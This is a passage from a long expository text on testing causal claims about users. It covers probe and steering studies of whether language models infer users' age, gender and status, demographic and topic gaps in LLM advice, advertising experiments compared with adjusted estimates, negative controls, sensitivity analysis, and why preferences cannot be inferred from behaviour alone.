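Take 1,000 invented accounts, of which 100 belong to minors. Suppose the system flags 90% of the minors and 10% of the adults. It then flags 90 minors and 90 adults:

share of flagged accounts that belong to adults = (900 × 0.10) / (900 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.90) = 90 / 180 = 50%

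The system classified 90% of accounts correctly, but half of the people it placed in the teen version are adults. A system that flagged nobody would also be right about 90% of accounts, without protecting any teenagers.

A more cautious default catches more minors at the cost of flagging more adults. The rates in this table are also invented:

| Setting | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
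|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if there is any doubt | 97 | 3 | 225 | 70% |
| Middle setting | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Flag only if fairly sure | 70 | 30 | 18 | 20% |

The best setting depends on the purpose. If missing a 13-year-old is much worse than making an adult take a selfie, the first row may be the best choice. The appeal makes that choice easier to defend because it lets adults correct the error. But they have to give up some privacy to appeal, and those who refuse will stay in the teen version.

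Appeals are also a poor way to measure the system's accuracy, because a 15-year-old with an adult account has every reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI could get a better estimate by verifying the ages of a random sample of accounts, both flagged and unflagged, and publishing both error rates. Some people would refuse to take part, which could bias the result, but documents can at least confirm a person's age. They can't confirm most other guesses about a user, such as what stresses someone most or whether they would be better off hearing less about dieting.

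## Whether a language model's picture of the user drives its answers

Suppose a user asks a language model what salary to request for a new job, and her earlier remarks suggest that she is a young woman. The model might suggest a lower figure because it has guessed her age and gender. Or it might make no such guess and suggest a lower figure because of something else in the conversation, such as an earlier question about cheap hostels. The two cases look the same from the outside, so researchers have tried to look inside the model.

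### Reading and changing a signal inside Llama 2 Chat

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers represents each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the user's age, from those numbers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used probes to look for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta.

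They needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, and such data were hard to find. They therefore had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user who had a given attribute. The instructions for a male user, for example, included making sure that the conversation reflected his gender. The researchers then trained the probes:

1. Add the start of a reply to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is".
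2. Record the 5,120 numbers that represent the last token at a given layer.
3. Train a probe on 80% of the conversations to tell one category, such as "male", from the rest.
4. Test it on the other 20%.

At the best layer, these "reading" probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

To find out whether the signal affected the model's answers, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of "control" probes on the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. They then altered the model's internal numbers while it wrote its answer:

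x′ = x + Nv

Here x is the original list of numbers, v is the direction in which a control probe's estimate rises, and N is the strength of the push, which they set to 8. For each attribute they chose 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, with pushes towards opposite categories, and GPT-4 judged which answer went with which category. It matched 93% to 100% of the pairs correctly; random guessing would get 50%.

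Some of the changes affected the facts the chatbot gave, not just its style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After its picture of the user was pushed towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

### How much the wording gives away

The probes' high scores seemed to show that the model had built a picture of its user. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared them with the scores of a much simpler classifier, which used only how often words, pairs of words and short strings of letters appeared in the same conversations.

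Garg proposes reading any probe's score against two reference points. The floor is how well a simple description of the input predicts the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. The gap between them is the headroom, and the useful figure is the share of it that the probe recovers:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The true ceiling is unknown for these conversations, so Garg set it at 100%.

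| Attribute | Most common answer | Floor from wording (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% (97–99%) | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% (89–94%) | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% (96–98%) | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% (95–98%) | 97% | 95% |

All four reading probes score within the floor's margin of error, and all four control probes score below the floor. The headroom is so small that the formula gives erratic results. The reading probe recovers 27% of the headroom for gender and −24% for education, although both scores are within two points of the floor.

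A probe that only matches the word-count floor could be reading a representation of the user's age, or it could be reading traces of the words that revealed it. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these attributes. They can't rule it out because any inference about a user has to come from what the user wrote, so even a model that had worked out everyone's age perfectly would have looked no better than the word counts.

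Probe accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones, which Chen and colleagues offered as one reason to think that the probes were reading more than raw text. This reason is weak because accuracy would rise with depth even if the probes were reading only a record of the wording. The last token of the added sentence is the same in every conversation, so its numbers carry no information about the user until the layers bring it in from earlier tokens.

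Other probes do much better on Garg's test. One set, from earlier research on whether models represent truth, learned from statements about which of two numbers is larger and was then tested on whether Spanish words had been translated correctly. The wording of the number statements didn't help with the translations, so the floor was 49%, about the same as guessing. The probes scored 97%, or 94% of the headroom.

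User attributes could be tested in a similar way. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2 Chat's, the baseline accuracy for gender fell to 76%, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. If a probe still scored 94% on that split, that would be much better evidence of a user model.

### What survives of the steering results

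Garg's floor concerns what a probe can read, and the paper says the method doesn't test whether a model uses that information. The steering experiment does test for an effect. The researchers kept the question the same and changed only the model's internal numbers, and the answer changed. That result holds even if a text classifier predicts age as well as the probe does.

The probes learned their directions from conversations in which the wording and the attribute went together, which makes it harder to say what pushing along those directions changed. If the imaginary poor users mostly talked about saving money, the direction labelled "low socioeconomic status" might instead represent "this conversation is about saving money". Pushing along it would lead the model to suggest cheaper flights either way. The conversations covered more than 100 topics for each attribute, so no single topic is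 likely to be responsible, but a cluster of related ones could be.

Another problem is that Chen and colleagues may have pushed the signal further than an ordinary conversation ever would, in which case the experiment shows what the signal can do but not what it usually does. They chose a strength of 8 after trying settings on a few other questions. The control probes also steered the model better than the reading probes did, but were slightly worse at reading the attributes. So the direction that best reveals an attribute isn't necessarily the one that most influences the answer.

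The researchers also gave 19 people a version of the chatbot with a dashboard showing the probes' estimates. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, where the estimate was wrong about the person but consistent with the chatbot's behaviour.

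That is some evidence that the signal affects the model's answers without an artificial push. But something in the man's messages could have caused both the estimate and the suggestion of dresses, which would make his wording a confounder. Setting the dashboard to "male" and asking again would show whether the signal can change the suggestion, though the strength of the push would still be artificial.

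### Advice that differs between groups

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, looked for effects on advice without changing anything inside the model. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from PRISM, a public dataset that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The questions were the same for everyone, and the correct answers did not depend on who was asking.

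Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B both gave different answers to different groups of users. In some areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed by a statistically significant amount between Black and white users or between women and men. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications. They were also less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits.

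Kearney and colleagues attribute the differences in medical advice to the model's "automatic and hidden implicit inferences of user identity", but their experiment doesn't test that explanation. They controlled for whether PRISM had asked people to discuss their values, something controversial or anything they liked, but not for the topic people then chose. They also didn't analyse which features of the conversations caused the differences, and they point out that some users may have stated their identity outright.

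With thousands of conversations, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability of each answer, which can shift without changing the answer a user would see. They also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence is most likely to show. The largest salary gap was just over $400.

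### A gap of $342 and a gap of $20,000

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, set out to measure these differences. They tested three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B) on the PRISM conversations and on 26,521 others from people in India and the United States. They recorded the models' answers to 50 questions from each of the five areas.

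Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342, about 0.6% of a $60,000 salary, and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, the groups furthest apart got different answers to at most two questions out of 50. Yet the salaries recommended after two different conversations could differ by up to $20,000.

The contrast is striking but slightly unfair, because it sets a difference between averages against the most extreme pair of individual conversations. A comparison of typical pairs of PRISM users is more informative. For Gemma, the average difference in recommended salary was:

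| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Same topic** | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| **Different topics** | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two people's figures differ by $4 to $25 more when they belong to different groups, and by $173 to $194 more when they discuss different topics. But two people from the same group who discuss the same topic still get figures about $1,500 apart, so neither group nor topic explains most of the variation here. One reason may be that PRISM's topics are broad, with only 22 clusters and a leftover category for the remaining 30% of conversations.

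The other dataset has 560 topics, each based on an opening message that the researchers supplied. In this dataset, a statistical model that combined topic, demographics and writing features accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations, and topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher figures, and those about tight budgets or looking for work led to lower ones, although none of these subjects has any bearing on what an employer should pay.

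The direction of the gaps also varies between studies. Kearney and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for older users, while Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower ones for younger users. The two studies used different models and different statistical controls, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, if all these models had simply learned the same stereotype about age and pay, their errors should be in the same direction.

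### How a topic can stand in for a group

Different groups of people tend to choose different topics, so a model that responds only to topic will treat the groups differently on average.

Suppose a model recommends $58,000 after any conversation about job hunting and $60,000 after any other, whoever the user is. Suppose also that 30% of younger users and 10% of older users have been discussing job hunting. The average recommendation is $59,400 for younger users and $59,800 for older ones. In general, if the model's answer depends only on topic:

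gap between groups A and B = Σ [P(topic t | A) − P(topic t | B)] × average answer after topic t

In the example, this comes to (0.30 − 0.10) × $58,000 + (0.70 − 0.90) × $60,000, or −$400. Nothing in this imaginary model represents age, but the gap is about as large as the gaps in the two studies.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found real cases of this kind. Younger people in PRISM were more likely to discuss job hunting, which helps explain their lower salary figures. People in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and for some reason conversations about pets made the models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor.

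When the researchers added topic to their statistical models, the influence of demographic features on the advice fell by about 15%. Topic is clearly the better predictor of how advice differs between conversations, but most of the association with demographics remained after accounting for it. The rest could come from finer differences in topic, aspects of style that the researchers didn't measure, or an inference the language model made about the user.

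A gap caused by topic still affects people. The hospital score described earlier did not use race and still ranked Black patients too low. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Telling a model to ignore who the user is won't help much if the model was responding to a conversation about hostels. When Neplenbroek and colleagues tried such an instruction, it worked only for the political questions. Someone who wants a salary figure unaffected by their holiday plans would probably do better to ask in a new chat with memory off.

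### Short chats and long histories

If the models had inferred their users' attributes, they should have been able to report them when prompted. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave 7,481 of the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model than the three they had tested for advice, and prompted it to guess seven attributes. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two, gender and English proficiency. On education, its F1 score was 33, while always guessing the most common answer scored 60. Like the model that was given the donated ChatGPT histories, it guessed "male" too often.

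The researchers also trained probes on Gemma and Llama. Most of the probes did better than guessing at some of the later layers, but not by much. When a probe chose between two equally common categories, the best scores were around 70, compared with about 50 for guessing.

Models have guessed users' attributes well in other research, and much of the difference probably comes from the text they were given. The language model that read the donated histories identified most users' countries, and other studies found that models came close to human performance with social media posts. The PRISM conversations are in English and average 3.4 turns, while a full ChatGPT history can contain months of messages and many more clues. Chen and colleagues' artificial conversations were also short, but they were written under instructions to make the user's attribute show.

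So a model may guess poorly about a user from a brief chat but well from a long history. The small gaps in advice were found in single conversations, so they may not predict well what happens when an assistant remembers a user for a year. Repeating the advice experiment with long histories would show whether the gaps grow, but not why, because a longer history gives the model more to infer from and also covers more topics.

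### Present, represented and used

Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one. A user's words can reveal their age without the model representing it, and the model can represent their age without using it to recommend a salary. Each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present in the text | Train a simple classifier on some users' words and test it on other users | It does no better than always guessing the most common answer |
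| The model represents it | Compare a probe with a text-only floor, using conversations where the floor is low | The probe scores no higher than the floor |
| The model uses it | Weaken or remove the signal while the model answers, without changing the text | The advice stays the same |

There is good evidence that people's writing often contains information about them. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple classifiers can infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. It adds that large language models may learn the same associations, and may hold information about a user that they deny having. That is plausible, but a classifier trained on comments can't test what a language model represents.

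A failed probe is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on the last token of each conversation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not keep its inferences about users at any fixed position in the text.

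Their method, circuit tracing, starts from an answer and works backwards to the neurons that contributed to it. For each neuron, it estimates:

contribution = a × ∂m/∂a

Here, a is the neuron's activity and m is the model's total score for its most likely next tokens. The researchers calculate the derivative in a simplified version of the model to estimate how much m would change if the neuron's activity rose slightly. They can then check the estimate by turning neurons up or down. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model normally answers "Austin". Suppressing a group of neurons associated with Texas made it name the capital of a different state.

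To study inferences about gender, the researchers wrote messages in which a user mentions something about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia fact box. They filled in the reply up to the gender field and had the model supply the next word. Some neurons contributed much more for one gender than for the others. The contribution of one of these neurons perfectly separated the prompts labelled "male" from the rest (AUC 1.0).

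This comes closer than a probe does to showing that the model uses the information, because it traces the signal to a particular answer. But the prompt had forced the model to state the user's gender as that answer, and Arora and colleagues describe their examples as relatively contrived. Several of the neurons they list seem to respond to the word "gender" itself, which was already in the fact box. Researchers could settle the argument about advice by starting the trace from a recommended salary, after a conversation that never mentioned gender. If the same neurons contributed, turning them down should change the figure. If neurons associated with budgets and hostels contributed instead, the explanation based on topic would look much stronger.

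## Ways to check whether an inference is causal

A randomised experiment is usually the best check on a causal claim, but experiments cost money, and some would be unethical or impossible. Analysts often work from ordinary records instead and try to remove confounding by comparing people who are alike in every way the records show. Online advertising is a good place to test this method because Facebook has run many large experiments on ads and holds detailed records about the same users. Researchers can set the experimental control group aside, estimate an ad's effect from the records alone, and compare that estimate with the experimental result.

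### Adjusted records against experiments in advertising

On days when people spend more time online, they see more ads and also do more of other things online. *Here, There, and Everywhere* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2011) named this activity bias and demonstrated it in three controlled experiments. In one, people who saw an ad searched for the brand far more than usual that day, for reasons unrelated to the ad. In another, many more people than usual signed up with a competitor on the day they saw the ad, although the ad had very little effect on those sign-ups. An analyst with these records but no control group might have concluded that the ad was helping the competitor.

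Targeting adds to the problem because platforms try to show ads to people who are likely to buy. For example, someone who searches for "ebay shoes" will probably buy shoes on eBay whether or not an ad appears (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015, *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*).

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) tested how much of this bias an analyst can remove. The researchers used 15 American campaigns that had run on Facebook as randomised experiments in 2015, with 2 million to 140 million users each. Each experiment randomly chose which users were eligible to see the ads. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared eligible users who had seen the ads with those who had not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to.

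They measured each ad's lift, which is the increase in purchases among people who saw it, as a percentage of what those people would have bought anyway. For one retailer's campaign, with 25.5 million users, the experiment gives the lift as follows:

1. In the eligible group, 0.045% of users bought something, compared with 0.033% of the control group. The difference is 0.012 percentage points.
2. Only 37% of eligible users saw an ad, and the ads could not have affected the rest. The effect on those who saw one is therefore 0.012 / 0.37, or about 0.033 points.
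3. Users who saw an ad bought at a rate of 0.079%. Without the ads, their rate would have been 0.079 − 0.033 = 0.046%.
4. The lift is 0.033 / 0.046, or 73% before rounding.

Eligible users who saw no ad bought at a rate of only 0.025%, so a simple comparison gives a lift of 216%. (The paper prints 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates and not the increase.) The researchers then tried five methods of adjustment, using age, gender, Facebook use, census data, online activity and a score that Facebook had built from many other characteristics. These are the results for four of the campaigns, with the simple comparisons corrected in the same way:

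| Campaign | Lift in the experiment | Simple comparison | After adjustment, by five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 117% | 49% to 94% |
| 4 (the retailer) | 73% | 216% | 37% to 100% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 3,974% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| 15 | 2.4% | 26% | −14% to −12% |

For the retailer, one method came within about a percentage point of the experiment's result, and another gave half the true lift. Without the experiment, nobody could have known which estimate was right. In campaign 15, all five methods gave negative estimates, which would mean that the ads had discouraged people from buying. Each method was off by more than a factor of three in half of the campaigns that measured purchases.

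In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether Facebook's own analysts could do better with more data and newer methods. They used 663 experiments from 2019 and 2020 and more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. Moakler worked at Meta, and the researchers believe that few if any advertisers could get data this detailed.

One of their methods used deep learning to predict each user's chance of seeing the ad, then sorted users into 100 groups with similar chances. Within a group, those who saw the ad and those who did not should be comparable, if the characteristics include every confounder. The estimated effect is:

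effect = Σ (share of exposed users who are in group j) × (buying rate of exposed users in j − buying rate of others in j)

The other method, double machine learning, also predicts the outcome itself, and applies each model only to users who were not in its training data. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Grouping by chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
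| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the median error of double machine learning was 57 percentage points, while the median true lift was 5%. Adjustment was still more accurate than the simple comparison in most cases. Depending on the outcome, double machine learning removed at least half of the bias in 52% to 66% of tests, but it made the bias worse in 16% to 21%.

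The researchers blame the data more than the models. An automatic auction chooses each ad a user sees, based on details of the moment that platforms rarely keep. Storing these details for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive, and an experiment is often cheaper.

Advertising is an especially hard case because the effects are small and an algorithm picks likely buyers. Adjustment has done better elsewhere. Gordon and Zettelmeyer's earlier paper cites a well-known job-training study in which early methods failed to reproduce the experimental result but improved ones later succeeded. Even on Facebook, adjustment worked better in the 2018 study for registrations and page views than for purchases. Few people would have found those pages without the ad, so less unrelated activity could be mistaken for its effect.

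### When a biased estimate will do, and what an experiment costs

Most firms still rely on records from ordinary business, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), partly because this doesn't require withholding ads from a control group. As with the offers discussed earlier, a biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. Fernández-Loría and Provost add that confounded data may even lead to better decisions than experimental data if there is much more of it, since a small experiment produces noisy estimates. If an ad pays for itself at a lift of 20%, the retailer would have been right to run its campaign whichever of the adjusted estimates it believed. The company behind campaign 9 would have wasted its money, and it could not have known this from its records.

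Experiments can need a great many people. Lewis and colleagues work through a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per customer. Customers spend $7 on average over two weeks, but individual spending varies widely, with a standard deviation of $75. A 5% increase is worth 35 cents in sales and 17.5 cents in profit, which is a healthy return of 25%. With Δ for the effect, σ for the standard deviation and N for the number of people in each group, the expected strength of the evidence is:

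t = √(N/2) × Δ/σ

With a million people in each group, the t-statistic is 3.3, which is usually enough to detect the effect. With 100,000 in each group, it is 1.04, and the experiment would fail to detect this profitable campaign's effect 74% of the time.

An experiment can also test a whole system, including the people who use it. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In another trial, randomly chosen caseworkers received job programme recommendations based on estimated treatment effects. They largely ignored the recommendations, so even perfect estimates would have changed little.

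### Negative controls

Someone who can't randomise can at least look for signs that an adjustment has failed. A negative control is an outcome that the supposed cause could not affect but a confounder would. The check works like this:

1. Name the confounder that might remain.
2. Choose an outcome that it would affect and the supposed cause could not.
3. Repeat the original analysis on that outcome, with the same adjustments.
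4. If the analysis finds an "effect" anyway, the adjustments have left some confounding in place.

Suppose that, after adjustment, people who saw a shoe ad on Tuesday bought 50% more shoes that day than people who did not. An analyst repeats the comparison for visits to weather pages and finds that the people who saw the ad made 30% more. A shoe ad does not make people check the weather, so the two groups must still differ in how active they were online.

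The 20% difference between the two figures measures the ad's effect only if activity inflates shoe buying and weather reading equally, and nothing in the data suggests that it does.

If both groups had read the same number of weather pages, the analyst could worry less about differences in activity. But the platform might still have picked people who were already shopping for shoes, and they needn't be more interested in the weather. Shoe purchases in the week before the campaign would be a better control for that problem, because an ad cannot affect what people bought before it ran.

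Timing could also help with the Instagram study. If teenagers who later saw many posts about bodies felt worse than their peers before they opened an account, the posts could not explain the whole difference.

### Sensitivity analysis

Another approach is to accept that a hidden confounder may exist and calculate how strong it would have to be. In the simplest case, the confounder is something a person either has or lacks, and it raises the outcome by the same amount in both groups. The false gap it creates is:

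gap = (how much it raises the outcome) × (how much more common it is in one group)

The video app from the beginning shows how this works. Night users were 37.5 percentage points more likely than others to watch for hours. An analyst who suspects a hidden cause can work out which combinations would explain the whole gap:

| If the hidden factor raises long viewing by | It must be more common among night users by |
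|---|---|
| 40 points | 94 points |
| 50 points | 75 points |
| 75 points | 50 points |

The analyst then has to judge whether a hidden factor that strong is plausible, commonly by comparing it with factors in the records. Suppose that being under 25 raises long viewing by 10 points and is 20 points more common among night users. Age then accounts for 2 points of the gap, so the hidden factor would have to account for nearly 19 times as much. Many analysts would find that reassuring and decide that night opening causes long viewing.

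They would be wrong, because insomnia fits the middle row of the table and explains the entire gap. Comparing a hidden factor with recorded ones is useful only if the records include something important.

In their 2018 study, Gordon and colleagues knew each campaign's true lift, so they could simulate a hidden variable strong enough to close the gap between the adjusted estimate and the experimental result. For the retailer, the variable had to be only about as informative as the census data, one of the weakest sets of characteristics. For campaign 9, it had to have between 5 and 10 times the explanatory power of everything they had recorded. In more than half of the campaigns, the variable had to be at least as informative as one or two of their better sets of characteristics.

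Small effects are the easiest to imitate. In the campaign that Lewis and colleagues describe, a successful ad explains a minute share of the variation in what people spend:

R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² = 0.0000054

A hidden difference between the groups that explained only 0.01% of the variation would look like an effect of $1.50 per person, more than four times the real effect. Most user models could not rule out a confounder that weak.

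### Changing one fact in the input

The previous two checks concern the world in which the data arose. A third concerns the system itself, and asks which facts its output depends on:

1. Take a real input, such as a user's record or a conversation.
2. Change one fact and keep everything else the same.
3. Run the system on both versions. If its answers vary by chance, run each version many times.
4. Repeat with other inputs, and include some edits that should make no difference, to see how much the output changes anyway.

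To test the salary advice discussed earlier, a researcher could change "I'm 24" to "I'm 54" in the same conversation and ask the same question. If the salary figure changes, topic cannot be the reason, because only the stated age differs. The test accounts proposed for the Instagram question are the same kind of test, run on a live service.

Edits can change more than the researcher intended. If a user writes "my husband" and the researcher changes it to "my wife", the model may infer a different gender, a different sexuality or both. Some edits also produce unlikely people, such as a 54-year-old studying for school exams, and the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats real users.

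A tester can also easily mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the person. If a tester changed the opening time in the video app's records from 2 a.m. to 2 p.m., a model trained on those records would lower its predicted chance of long viewing from 60% to 22.5%. That drop would show that the model relies on the opening time, even though the time has no effect on how long anyone watches.

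### Estimating value from one clear signal

None of these checks shows what people want. Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to estimate this from behaviour on Twitter, where Belli worked (*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, 2020). Twitter sends notifications about posts that its algorithm predicts a user will like. Users may open the notification, reply to the post, watch its video or linger on it, and any of these could mean several things. But they can also click "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody does this to a notification they value. They called this click an anchor because they used its assumed meaning to work out what the other actions mean.

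Invented numbers show how one anchor can be enough. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, of which users value half, and that users open 400. They click "See less often" on 100, none of which they value, and they had opened 20 of those. If the 100 are typical of unwanted notifications, users open 20% of those they don't want:

- Users opened 20% of the 500 unwanted notifications, which is 100.
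- The other 300 opened notifications must have been ones they valued.
- An opened notification therefore has a 300 / 400 = 75% chance of being valued.

The calculation depends on the 100 being typical, and they might not be, because people often open something to see what it is before they reject it. Suppose users had opened 60 of the 100. The calculation would then attribute 300 of the 400 opened notifications to unwanted ones, leaving an opened notification with only a 25% chance of value, and opening would look like a sign of dislike. If they had opened 90, the calculation would attribute 450 opened notifications to unwanted ones, more than the 400 actually opened, and the chance of value would be −12.5%, which is impossible.

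Milli and colleagues ran into both problems with real data from millions of users. They compared three models, each of which started from a 50% chance that the user valued a notification:

| What the user did | All behaviours unrelated, given value | Opening doesn't affect "See less often" | Opening can lead to "See less often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
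| Clicked a link | 0% | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 36% | 57% | 93% |

The zeros in the first column are negative probabilities that the researchers raised to zero. In the second column, most behaviours count as evidence against value. The third column allows for people looking before they reject, and all the behaviours there count as evidence for value. Adding this one link between two behaviours changed a click from evidence against value to evidence for it.

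To add that link, the researchers needed other data on how often people open notifications they don't want. They used notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that users valued none of them. They call this method rough and warn that the algorithm may have raised clicks for reasons other than value.

Their main evidence for the third model is that its results look sensible, with replies counting for more than clicks, for example. This is weak evidence, because they had already rejected the other two models for giving results that didn't look sensible. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers but do not report having done so. The 93% figure for replies also fits poorly with the later finding that people on X reply to posts almost regardless of their values. This may be because notifications attract friendlier replies than the main feed. But someone who enjoys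 an argument, or is drawn into one, may never click "See less often", so the anchor would miss the problem.

Choosing an anchor requires some knowledge of users. The researchers chose not to treat a "like" as proof that a user values a post, because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want

The anchor depends on someone deciding in advance what one behaviour means. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person in three parts. The reward R is what the person wants. The planner p is how they turn wants into actions, including all their biases and mistakes. The policy π is what they do in every situation:

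p(R) = π

The observer in their proof knows π perfectly, so more records would not help. The task is to work backwards to R. Consider the owner of the smart pantry, who finishes a large bag of Doritos every evening. All of these explanations fit:

| What the owner wants | How the owner acts on it |
|---|---|
| To finish the bag | Does whatever they most want at that moment |
| Not to finish the bag | Does whatever they least want at that moment |
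| Nothing in particular | Does the same thing whatever they want |
| To eat less | Plans sensibly in the shop, then gives in once the bag is open |

In fact any reward at all fits any behaviour, because it can always go with a planner that produces that behaviour regardless.

Scientists often face several explanations that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Their argument runs as follows:

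1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, and run it to obtain π.
2. Add a short instruction: "do π, whatever the reward". This is a complete explanation in which the person wants nothing.
3. Its length is at most K(p, R) + c, where c is the small cost of the extra instruction. An explanation that is clearly absurd is therefore among the simplest available.

A similar trick reverses what the person wants. If −p is a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then:

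(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

For every explanation in which the owner wants to eat less, there is another in which they want to eat more and err in the opposite direction. Turning one into the other adds only two minus signs to the program, so the two are nearly the same length and we cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

The proof assumes a programming language in which steps like these are short, since someone could always design a language that favours the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice. If they are right, a system that looked only for the shortest explanation would choose an absurd one.

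### Adding assumptions, or asking people

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Designers therefore have to decide which assumptions to give a machine.

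A popular one is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action)

This assumption rules out an owner who always does what they least want. It also treats every mistake as noise. Since the Doritos disappear every evening, a system that made this assumption would conclude that the owner wants them very much.

Other researchers build in particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, and estimate the bias and the preferences together. Such a model could explain why someone buys small bags in the shop but finishes large ones at home. It works to the extent that the researchers have chosen the right bias. A more flexible approach learns how a person plans. It starts by assuming that mistakes are random, then adjusts that assumption to fit systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this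 a promising first try.

The other response is to ask the owner, which often helps in practice. But the proof still applies, because answering a question is also behaviour, and a system has to assume that the answer reflects what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

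Anyone can understand and dispute the assumption that people usually mean what they say about snacks, which isn't true of the weights in a ranking formula. Some needs can also be measured without looking at behaviour. For example, a doctor can find out that a patient's blood pressure is too high without inferring the patient's preferences.

### The checks side by side

This table puts these checks next to those from the earlier cases.

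| Check | Question it answers | What it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Does the action change the outcome on average? | Power to assign the action by chance, and often very many people | The effect on one individual, or on anything nobody measured |
| Estimating treatment effects | Who gains most from the action? | Plenty of experimental data | Who ought to come first |
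| Adjusting for recorded characteristics | Does the link remain among people who look alike in the records? | Records of every important confounder | Whether a hidden confounder explains the link |
| Negative control | Has the adjustment left confounding in place? | An outcome that the confounder affects and the supposed cause cannot | That no other confounder remains |
| Sensitivity analysis | How strong would a hidden confounder have to be? | A judgement about what strength is plausible | Whether such a confounder exists |
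| Direct measure of need | Does a score track need, or only a proxy? | An independent measure for a sample of people | Whether help would work |
| Asking people, at once or after they know the outcome | Do they want, or still approve of, what they reacted to? | Honest answers from a representative sample | Whether getting it would be good for them |
| Anchor | How strongly does each behaviour suggest value? | One behaviour of known meaning, and a correct model of how the others relate to it | Whether the anchor means what the designer assumed |
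| Transfer test | Does the model work on new people, places or times? | A complete group held out from training | Which way the causation runs |
| Editing one fact, or using matched test accounts | Does the system's output depend on that fact or behaviour? | The ability to run the system repeatedly | Whether the fact matters in the person's life |
| Retraining without one change | Which part of an update altered the system's behaviour? | Several training runs | A clean share of the blame for changes that act together |
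| Probe compared with a text-only floor | Does a model represent more about the user than the wording gives away? | Conversations in which the wording alone is a poor guide | Whether the model uses what it represents |
| Steering or suppressing an internal signal | Can the signal change the answer? | Access to the model's internal activity | What the signal stands for, or how much it matters at ordinary strength |
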